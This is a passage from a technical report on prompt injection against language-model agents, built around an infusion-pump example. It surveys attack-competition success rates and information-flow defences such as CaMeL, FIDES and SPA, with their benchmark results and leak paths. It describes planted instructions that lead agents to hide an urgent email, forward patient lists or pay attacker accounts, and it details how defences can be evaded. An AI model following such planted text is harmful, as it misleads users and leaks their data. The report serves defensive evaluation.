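To meet these conditions, the researchers added the adapter, weight precision, model version, number format and salt to the labels. This eliminated every mix-up they had found and still let matching configurations share entries. Any change in response time was too small to distinguish from normal variation. Storage grew with the number of configurations, from 214 megabytes for one to 856 megabytes for four. When the entries no longer fitted in a fixed amount of storage, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests a second.

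This protection is structural, but it covers only the differences that someone has listed. Song and colleagues also wrote a checker that changes one setting at a time and reports whether the entries change while the label stays the same. When they left out a setting that controls how the model represents word positions, the checker found the omission only because they had included that setting in its tests. The protection also depends on how adapters are identified. SGLang labels them by name and location, so replacing an adapter's weights under the same name caused a mix-up until the researchers used a fingerprint of the contents instead. Their vLLM version still identifies adapters by name, so it would presumably miss the same change.

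## Attack trials on models that read untrusted text

Separate caches keep one hospital's text out of another hospital's answers, but the pump's language model still has to read the patient's own notes. Someone could plant a line in those notes that changes what the model does, an attack called prompt injection. Researchers test a model's resistance by attacking it hundreds or thousands of times and counting how many attacks succeed.

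### Why the context window has no enforced boundary

A kernel keeps the model's program out of the limiter's memory by leaving a page out of a table. A language model has no equivalent for the text it reads. To produce each token, it compares the current position with every earlier token and combines their values, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. In the standard design, the weight that position *i* gives to token *j* is

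*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is a relevance score that depends on the token's key, and the sum covers every token up to position *i*. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, and it never gives a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the window held only two tokens, one from the developer's instructions with a score of 4 and one from the notes with a score of 0. The token from the notes would get 1.8 per cent of the weight. If training widened the gap to 10, that token would still get about 0.005 per cent.

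A developer could force the attention weight on the notes to zero, as models already do for tokens that come later in the text. But then the model couldn't read the notes, which it needs to write its message. The developer wants the notes to supply facts without changing the task, but the same calculation lets them do both.

### Markers, training and labels

The simplest attempt at a boundary is a role marker, a special token that shows whether the next passage comes from the developer, the user or a tool. The serving software can stop outsiders from inserting a real marker, but not from writing text that resembles one. The model also processes a real marker as just another token in its input.

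Developers therefore train models to respect the markers. They show the model many documents that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the original task. But an attacker can look for wording that the training examples didn't cover.

A marker at the start of a long untrusted document may lose its effect further on, so some methods label all of the untrusted text. Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way to isolate untrusted inputs. Some experimental models build the label into the architecture by shifting or rotating the list of numbers that represents each token from a document. An attacker who controls only the text can't remove this label, because the software adds it afterwards.

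The label can therefore be completely reliable, but the model's response to it is still learned. A kernel checks each access against a fixed rule and blocks the forbidden ones. The model has no such rule to stop it from treating a labelled token as an instruction, so developers have to run trials to find out how often it does.

### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public attack competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios involved agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the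 assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

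That definition suits a study of hidden attacks, but it understates the problem for a safety claim. If the pump's model silenced an alarm and then told the nurse, the alarm would still be silent. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, nearly twice its published rate, while the more resistant models did so in 1 to 3 per cent.

A low average can also hide weak spots. Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 0.5 per cent average is therefore little reassurance to a developer whose product resembles one of those 13 scenarios.

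Under the rules, attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Because of these advantages, Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in real use. But the limit applies only to attackers no better than the participants, who worked by hand for a few weeks.

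The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A manufacturer who used one company's model to check another's work would therefore get less protection than if the two models failed independently, because one text might mislead both.

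More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85 per cent on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack rates was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how each company trains its models. Training a model specifically to ignore planted instructions was not enough by itself. Meta had done this with SecAlign-70B, yet the model belonged to a group of openly available models that were generally easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models.

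### Results for newer models

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, choosing ones that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results for 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

| Model | Success at one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
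| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not given | 43.9% |

The Claude models had no extra safeguards in this test. The GPT models ran on OpenAI's public service, which may have had some. Companies' own reports are harder to compare. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services.

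The July system card also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts at each, when the model ran in auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. In auto mode, detectors called probes look for planted instructions in the text that tools return, and a classifier can block dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 reasoned before acting, and in 15 when it did not.

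Attackers succeeded against a related model, Claude Mythos 5, in 71 scenarios without the safeguards and in none with them. The zero results are therefore evidence about the whole product, including its safeguards, and don't show that the model itself can tell instructions from data. A manufacturer who used the same model without the safeguards couldn't rely on those results.

By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attack success rates of 0.1 per cent at one attempt and 1.0 per cent within 15, the lowest of any model tested. The same Opus 5 model that was tested in July did worse this time, at 0.4 and 4.8 per cent. The benchmark now included new attacks and scenarios, and Opus 5 ran with classifiers that sent some requests to an older model.

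Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test but was more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

### What happened when the attacker improved

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist as developers learn from it. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and training. Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported results for the existing version of Shade and a new one that Gray Swan had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reasoned before acting.

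| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Against Opus 5, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, even with the probes on. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Few real attackers could practise on an exact copy of their target, but the manufacturer of a device that anyone can buy couldn't rule this out.

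Part of the increase came from the way Anthropic's safeguards interact. A classifier for cybersecurity misuse sends suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack than Opus 5. In July, before the tests included this arrangement, the older attacker succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5. In September, Opus 4.8 answered 57 per cent of the requests, and the same attacker's success rate was almost five times as high. The safeguard against misuse had made hijacking more likely, and engineers look for this kind of dependency in a dependent failure analysis.

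All of the stronger attacker's successes in the Fable 5.1 trials came from answers by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier had already removed about 64 per cent of the requests, and those that remained may have been easier to resist. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 itself.

Other defences have failed in the same way. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues beat twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Dziemian and colleagues note that such attacks can easily get past defences whose developers had reported an attack success rate of zero. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

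### What the counts can establish

A model that resists every attack in a trial may still fail later. If all *n* independent attempts fail, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. The browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode had 1,290 attempts, so the limit would be 3/1,290, or 0.23 per cent, if the attempts were independent. But the 10 attempts in each scenario faced the same web page, task and tools, and may have tended to succeed or fail together. If each scenario counts as only one attempt, the limit is 3/129, or 2.3 per cent. Both limits apply only to scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

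Anthropic's other figures show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt would give a 3.0 per cent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁵) of at least one success in 15 attempts, but the reported figure was 2.0 per cent. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even 0.15 per cent, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2, would give 2.2 per cent.

Older models show the same pattern more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 very strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

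| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported figures are lower than independence predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model is immune in 96 scenarios out of 100, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success in the other 4. Averaged over all 100 scenarios, the chance of a successful attack is 0.2 per cent after one attempt and 2.1 per cent after 15, close to the figures for Opus 5. After 200 attempts it would be 4 per cent, far below the 33 per cent that independence predicts.

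This helps the 96, but in the other 4 an attacker with 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The pump's manufacturer can't tell from the average which group the pump belongs to. In an extreme case, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test but usually failed to resist them in the graphical interface. The manufacturer would have to run trials on the pump's own notes, tools and messages, because a general benchmark could only suggest what to test.

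### Why these rates are not integrity levels

Attack rates are not directly comparable with the figures for safety integrity levels (SILs), because the three rates for the same model can't be measurements of one underlying failure rate. Read as failure rates, 0.2 per cent would fall within the range for SIL 2, the 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts would fall within the range for SIL 1, and 90.93 per cent would be far outside every level.

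An integrity level concerns the average over the situations a safety function will meet. If P(*x*) is how often situation *x* occurs and *f*(*x*) is the chance of failing in it, the average is

Σₓ P(*x*) *f*(*x*)

An attacker looks for the *x* with the largest *f*(*x*) rather than drawing situations from P, so the relevant figure is closer to the maximum than to the average. Suppose a model fails every time it reads a particular sentence, which appears by chance in 1 document in 10 million. The average failure rate would be low enough for any integrity level, but someone who knew the sentence could make the model fail every time.

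Attackers can also reuse successful attacks, because all copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks against the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker might need about 200 attempts to find one that works on Opus 4.5. If the attacker then sent it to 1,000 hospitals that used the model in the same way, about 500 of their systems would fail, compared with the 5 expected from the average rate.

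Failure statistics do suit instruction-like text that gets into the notes by accident. A line such as "Summaries should leave out infusion rates", copied from a hospital template, appears whether or not the model will follow it. If such lines occurred in 1 set of notes in 1,000 and the model followed 1 in 50 of them, 1 message in 50,000 would go wrong. A manufacturer could estimate both rates from a representative sample of real notes. Attack trials provide neither, because testers write the text to be as effective as possible.

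For deliberate attacks, a manufacturer would also need to know how often people will try and how skilled they will be. Both can change after the device goes on sale, and so can the model. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A manufacturer who moved to each new version would have to repeat the trials every time, because newer versions are not always more resistant. If the manufacturer kept the old version for the life of the device, attackers would have years to search for a weakness, and any they found would keep working.

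### Whether trained resistance can be good enough

Optimists point to how quickly attack success rates have fallen. In the browser tests without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.8 in May and 3.7 per cent against Opus 5 in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its title from the finding that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Real attackers also work under worse conditions than testers, because they usually don't know which instructions and tools an agent has, and repeated failures may give them away.

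Safety engineers accept imperfect barriers. Rushby accepted software checks on memory even though a stray particle could defeat them, because the added risk was too small to matter. A defender of trained resistance could argue that the risk is also too small to matter when a model follows one planted instruction in 1,000, especially if the worst result is a badly worded reminder about an empty bag.

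Sceptics reply that a low rate of successful attacks is not a boundary. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader objected that the research behind this claim is about users who persuade a model to break its own rules, and that a different architecture might still separate trusted from untrusted tokens. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

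Even a low success rate can also let many attacks through when agents read a lot of text. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. If attackers planted instructions in 10,000 of the documents that a company's agents read, a success rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 10 successful attacks. PYMNTS describes the 1 per cent rate that Anthropic had reported for an earlier browser agent as a meaningful risk.

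Rushby's argument about a stray particle needs a stable estimate of the added risk. Nobody can give one for attacks on a model, so the comparison with his particle fails on this point, although it is the optimists' best argument. Particles strike bits regardless of how much damage results, so engineers can measure how often they strike and expect the rate to stay about the same. The success rate of attacks on Opus 5, however, rose from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent when the attacker improved, with no change to the model.

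This matters less when the harm is small. If the pump's model could only choose among eight messages that a pharmacist had approved, a manufacturer might reasonably accept some successful attacks. Trained resistance would reduce how often nurses received the wrong message. But it couldn't rule out that some text in the notes would make the model send a harmful value to the dose limiter. To guard against that, the manufacturer would have to assume that an attack can succeed and use controls outside the model to limit its effects.

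## Data-flow controls around a model, and their benchmark results

Text planted in a document does harm only when it changes something outside the model, such as an email, a payment or a value sent to the dose limiter. Developers who doubt that a model will always resist such text can limit what the text can affect. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) argue in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that prompt injection is fundamentally a data-flow problem. The usual tool is information-flow control, which labels data by origin or secrecy and blocks actions that would break a rule about those labels. Ordinary code outside the model applies the rule, so a document's wording cannot change it.

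Suppose a nurse tells an agent, "Summarise the latest email about pump 12 and send the summary to Dr Lee, whose address is in the email." An outsider wrote part of that email and might have planted an instruction to forward the patient list, a false address for Dr Lee, or a sentence that makes the summary leave out a fault. Any of these could work on an ordinary agent, because it reads the email in the same context window it uses to choose its next tool call.

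### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent between two models. The planner takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The reader reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The planner refers to the reader's answers by name, without seeing what they contain. The nurse's task would take four steps:

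1. The planner fetches the email, which the software stores as $email.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarise $email, and the software stores the answer as $summary.
3. The planner asks the reader for Dr Lee's address, and the software stores it as $address.
4. The planner tells the email tool to send $summary to $address.

The instruction to forward the patient list reaches only the reader, in steps 2 and 3, and the reader has no tool that could forward anything. This protection holds however persuasive the instruction is.

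The reader returns the false address in step 3, and in step 4 the planner sends the summary to the outsider. The split prevents new tool calls but doesn't check the values in the planned ones. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a hijacked reader copies the user's notes into a reply and the planner sends it.

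### CaMeL

The Google DeepMind researchers designed CaMeL to check those values. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, before any model reads the email:

```
email = get_latest_email("pump 12")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", email)
address = ask_reader("Find Dr Lee's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body=summary)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where the data came from and who may read it. Since the reader found the address in the email, the address inherits the email's tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might always allow the agent to fetch email but only allow sending to a trusted recipient. The interpreter would then stop at the last line and ask the nurse to approve the outsider's address.

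It would also stop there if the address were genuine, because a genuine address from the same email would have the same tags. Unless Dr Lee is already on a list of trusted recipients, the nurse has to answer the same question either way. Willison worries that people who constantly face such questions will start approving everything. The hospital could avoid the question by having the agent look up Dr Lee in the staff directory, but then the email would no longer determine who receives the summary.

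CaMeL's protection also depends on someone writing the policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that without them, CaMeL still separates the two models but does not check data flows.

### FIDES

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a trust label, which is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and

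readers(*x* with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If the nurse, Dr Lee and a pharmacist may read the pump's log, and the nurse, Dr Lee and a technician may read the email, only the nurse and Dr Lee may read a text based on both.

The planner's context window has a label too. If the planner read the email directly, its context would become untrusted, and FIDES would then block any tool call with serious consequences. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planner only trusted results. The planner can query a separate reader about a variable, or open the variable and be subject to the resulting restrictions.

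In the nurse's task, the address is an untrusted variable. The policy for sending messages can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message, so FIDES blocks the false address when the planner tries to send. If the planner opened the email and followed the instruction to forward the patient list, FIDES would block the forwarding call because the context was no longer trusted. The secrecy rule would also block it because the outsider is not permitted to read the list.

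| Planted text | Dual-model pattern | CaMeL with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to forward the patient list | Blocked: the reader has no tools | Blocked: the reader has no tools | Blocked at the reader, or at the forwarding call if the planner opened the email |
| False address for Dr Lee | Not blocked | Blocked when sending | Blocked when sending |
| Sentence that makes the summary omit a fault | Not blocked | Not blocked if the policy allows untrusted text in the message | Not blocked if the policy allows untrusted text in the message |

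A similar rule could stop the infusion pump's model from passing a weight from the patient's notes to the dose limiter. It would block correct weights as well as wrong ones, so the nurse would have to enter the weight by hand, as in the design that closed this path without labels.

### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Testers plant instructions in the data that tools return, then count how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal and how often it completes the user's task.

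Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack written with knowledge of the agent's tools. They compared FIDES with an ordinary agent and with a planner that stores untrusted results in variables but can neither open those variables nor ask a reader about them. The completion rates below were measured without attacks and averaged over the four settings.

| Design | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
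|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Variables the planner cannot open | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The label checks stopped every attack even on the ordinary agent, but they halved the number of tasks it completed. FIDES recovered about 8 percentage points of the loss, and 16 with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The ordinary agent with checks did better than FIDES only on travel, completing 73 per cent of tasks compared with 41, because many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data and GPT-4o sometimes misused the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks.

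Two choices by the researchers make the zeros less impressive. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore matched the attacks exactly. A hospital would have to label its data without knowing where attackers will write, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusted would pass the trust check. The researchers also excluded attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality, but for the pump, an altered message to a nurse could be the main danger.

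Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Their own agent, which always applies label checks and comes with machine-checked theorems, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

These designs also need extra steps. An ordinary agent makes two tool calls to check three emails for a meeting request and add the meeting to a calendar. In Costa and colleagues' example, FIDES makes five, including two questions to the reader model. The reader can be smaller and cheaper than the planner because it neither plans nor writes code.

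### Adaptive attacks and changing plans

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a language model had repeatedly rewritten, using only the information an outsider would have about which ones worked. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for planted instructions, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Of five defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on this agent, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, also stopped nearly all the rewritten ones. Across all the models and tasks tested, some defences still gave protection, especially those that limit what the agent can do instead of trying to recognise attacks.

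Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let a document determine the action, as in "do whatever the email asks". CaMeL's method is hard to apply to such requests because the planner has to write the program before the email's instructions are known.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark around this problem. Each of its 60 tasks requires the agent to change its plan after reading something and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so a defence can look both safe and useful there by sticking to the original plan. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, were much less useful on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues cite a result in which CaMeL completed none of the tasks and let through none of the attacks, the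 same score that an agent would get by doing nothing.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) draws the same contrast between the designs. CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results, while FIDES can read them, but its next actions are then more tightly restricted. *Language-Based Agent Control* is more flexible still, because it lets the reading model call tools itself, with label rules restricting those calls once the model has read untrusted data.

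### Wrong answers from the reader

No policy on tool calls can ensure that the reader answers correctly. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define the missing property, which they call judgment integrity. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision when the user asks *q* about data *d*, and let δ be an addition that would not change the right answer. The agent has judgment integrity if, for every such δ,

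*J*(*q*, *d* with δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Qu and colleagues give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a better review when a paper praises itself. The reviewed paper contains no instruction, and the agent makes no forbidden tool call. They judge that CaMeL fully controls whose instructions the agent follows and where data goes, but does not provide judgment integrity.

In the nurse's task, the email might say that experienced staff consider a particular alarm routine, and the reader might then leave it out of the summary. The hospital could forbid untrusted text in outgoing messages, but then the agent could never send a summary of an email. The hospital could also test the reader with many misleading additions, but the definition covers every possible δ, so the tests would have the same limits as other attack trials.

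### Labels that spread

A model's answer may draw on anything in its context window, so the software has to give the answer the combined restrictions of everything there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls more precise tracking through a language model an open problem. One proposal replaces fixed labels with estimates of how much information an answer carries about each source. Another, which Costa and colleagues mention, finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone.

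Without such methods, restrictions accumulate quickly. If 1 in 20 of the items an agent reads is untrusted, the chance that its context is still trusted is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, after 20 items and about 8 per cent after 50.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured this effect, known as label creep, in a simulator. The loss of usefulness depended strongly on how the components were connected (correlations of up to 0.96), and also on the system's size and how tools were allocated. Developers can therefore reduce the loss by giving tools to the right components, but design alone could not eliminate it. The paper concludes that agents also need a way to relax labels deliberately.

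### Deliberate releases of data

FIDES can relax a label when the answer carries very little information. If the planner needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, the software can restrict the reader's answer to "yes" or "no", and a policy can let the planner see that answer and still act. The email then contributes one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. But this limit on information doesn't limit the harm it can do. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, and a single bit is enough to decide whether an alarm goes off.

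Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it. Garby and colleagues object that it is hard to audit, because a reviewer who sees that a value got through cannot tell whether it was released intentionally or leaked. Their system requires the programmer to mark every release explicitly in the code.

Secrets can also leak through the agent's choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that sends the number 1 if the reader gives one answer and 0 if it gives another. Neither number comes from the private text, but the recipient learns something about the text from which number arrives. FIDES is not designed to stop such leaks. Full noninterference would stop them, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would effectively ban almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads a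 secret.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that extract private information without planting any instructions. In one, the attacker asks the agent to tidy a list of true and invented facts about a patient, and the entries it refuses to delete reveal which facts are true. In another, the attacker invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, runs outside the agent's conversation and checks every attempt to write or share data. In the shared-document attack, it reduced the proportion of private items that leaked from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences.

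FlowSeal still uses a language model to decide whether a proposed message reveals a protected record. The attacker can't prevent this check from running or talk to the model that performs it, but that model can make mistakes. Across all the tests, up to 3.3 per cent of items leaked.

### Agents that keep data between requests

Many agents save results for later use, and the saved results can contain an attack. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice in which an attacker has put a false account number. On Tuesday, the user says, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." Checks that cover only Tuesday's documents would miss the false number.

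SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its trust and secrecy labels, and a description such as "invoice from Acme". On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description. It writes a complete plan, and the software checks all the plan's data flows before running any of it. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number still has Monday's labels. If the policy requires a trusted account number, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planner can't revise a rejected plan, because an attacker could influence the revision.

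Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano. They also split the 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests, so that later requests depended on saved results.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
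| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The remaining 0.2 per cent may be a scoring error. AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plans, and those two would account for the whole figure if this test had as many attacks as the single-request test. Hiding the saved values did little harm. With checks on, later requests retrieved the right saved result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where it was available.

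On single requests, 4 of the 949 attacks succeeded only without the checks, while the checks cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. If the checks had no effect, chance would still produce that four-to-zero split 1 time in 16. The measured security gain is small for such a large loss of completed tasks, but most of AgentDojo's attacks are planted instructions, which SPA's planner never reads, with or without label checks. The checks matter more for false values such as Monday's account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark tests delayed attacks only weakly.

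### Permissions after a conversation is summarised

When a long conversation fills the context window, many agents have a model summarise the earlier messages and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that this can undermine systems such as Progent, which derive an agent's permissions from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the software inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

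In one test, a user gives an agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice contains the attacker's account number but no instructions. After the conversation has been compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Progent never allowed a payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but it allowed one in 290 of 320 cases (91 per cent) when it worked from the summary. The rate fell to 59 per cent when a newer model wrote the permissions.

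Better summaries may not solve this. In other tests, newer models flagged planted instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged an account number that looked like ordinary data. Fixing the permissions at the start of the conversation avoids the problem but makes the agent much less useful. In conversations with two tasks, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 cases with fixed permissions and in 41 of 60 with new permissions for each request.

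CaMeL did better because it attaches permissions to values rather than to the request. After compaction, 3 of 36 attacks still succeeded, but none did when the researchers removed the planted text from the summary. The dual-model pattern assumes that the planner reads only trusted text, and a summary that quotes an attacker breaks that assumption.

Fei and colleagues propose a gate that gives the permission system only the user's own messages. The software adds an authentication code to each message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent is not allowed to take any action. They tested the gate in 40 attacked conversations.

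| Permissions based on | Agent reads | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, before compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

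The gate adds less than half a millisecond per request. It can't help when the user lets a document supply the important value, as when the nurse tells the agent to take Dr Lee's address from the email. The hospital would then have to authenticate the email's source.

### What benchmarks add to a built-in guarantee

If the planner never receives an email, nothing in the email can make it choose a different tool. This follows from the design, so running more attacks would not strengthen the argument. Finding out how many tasks the agent can still complete requires a benchmark, which can also reveal that the software doesn't follow the design. For example, Fei and colleagues tried a version of the gate that did not check for missing messages in 76 conversations, and it accepted an incomplete list in all of them.

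A benchmark can't show that no attack exists. SPA's result of no successes in 949 attempts puts the success rate below about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but only for independent attacks like those in the test. CaMeL also let through almost none of AgentDojo's attacks, but Garby and colleagues analysed how it tracks labels and found two ways it can leak secrets.

One leak involves a step that the program skips. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" only if a customer's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. An email that depends on the variable can then reveal that the balance is high.

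The other leak is outside the part of the program that CaMeL tracks. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on a secret, and ordinary code starts another attempt after a block. Each attempt reveals at most one bit, but an attacker who can cause repeated attempts could recover the whole secret. A correct proof about the tracked part would miss this leak unless it also covered the code that restarts the plan.

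## Theorems about agents that read untrusted text

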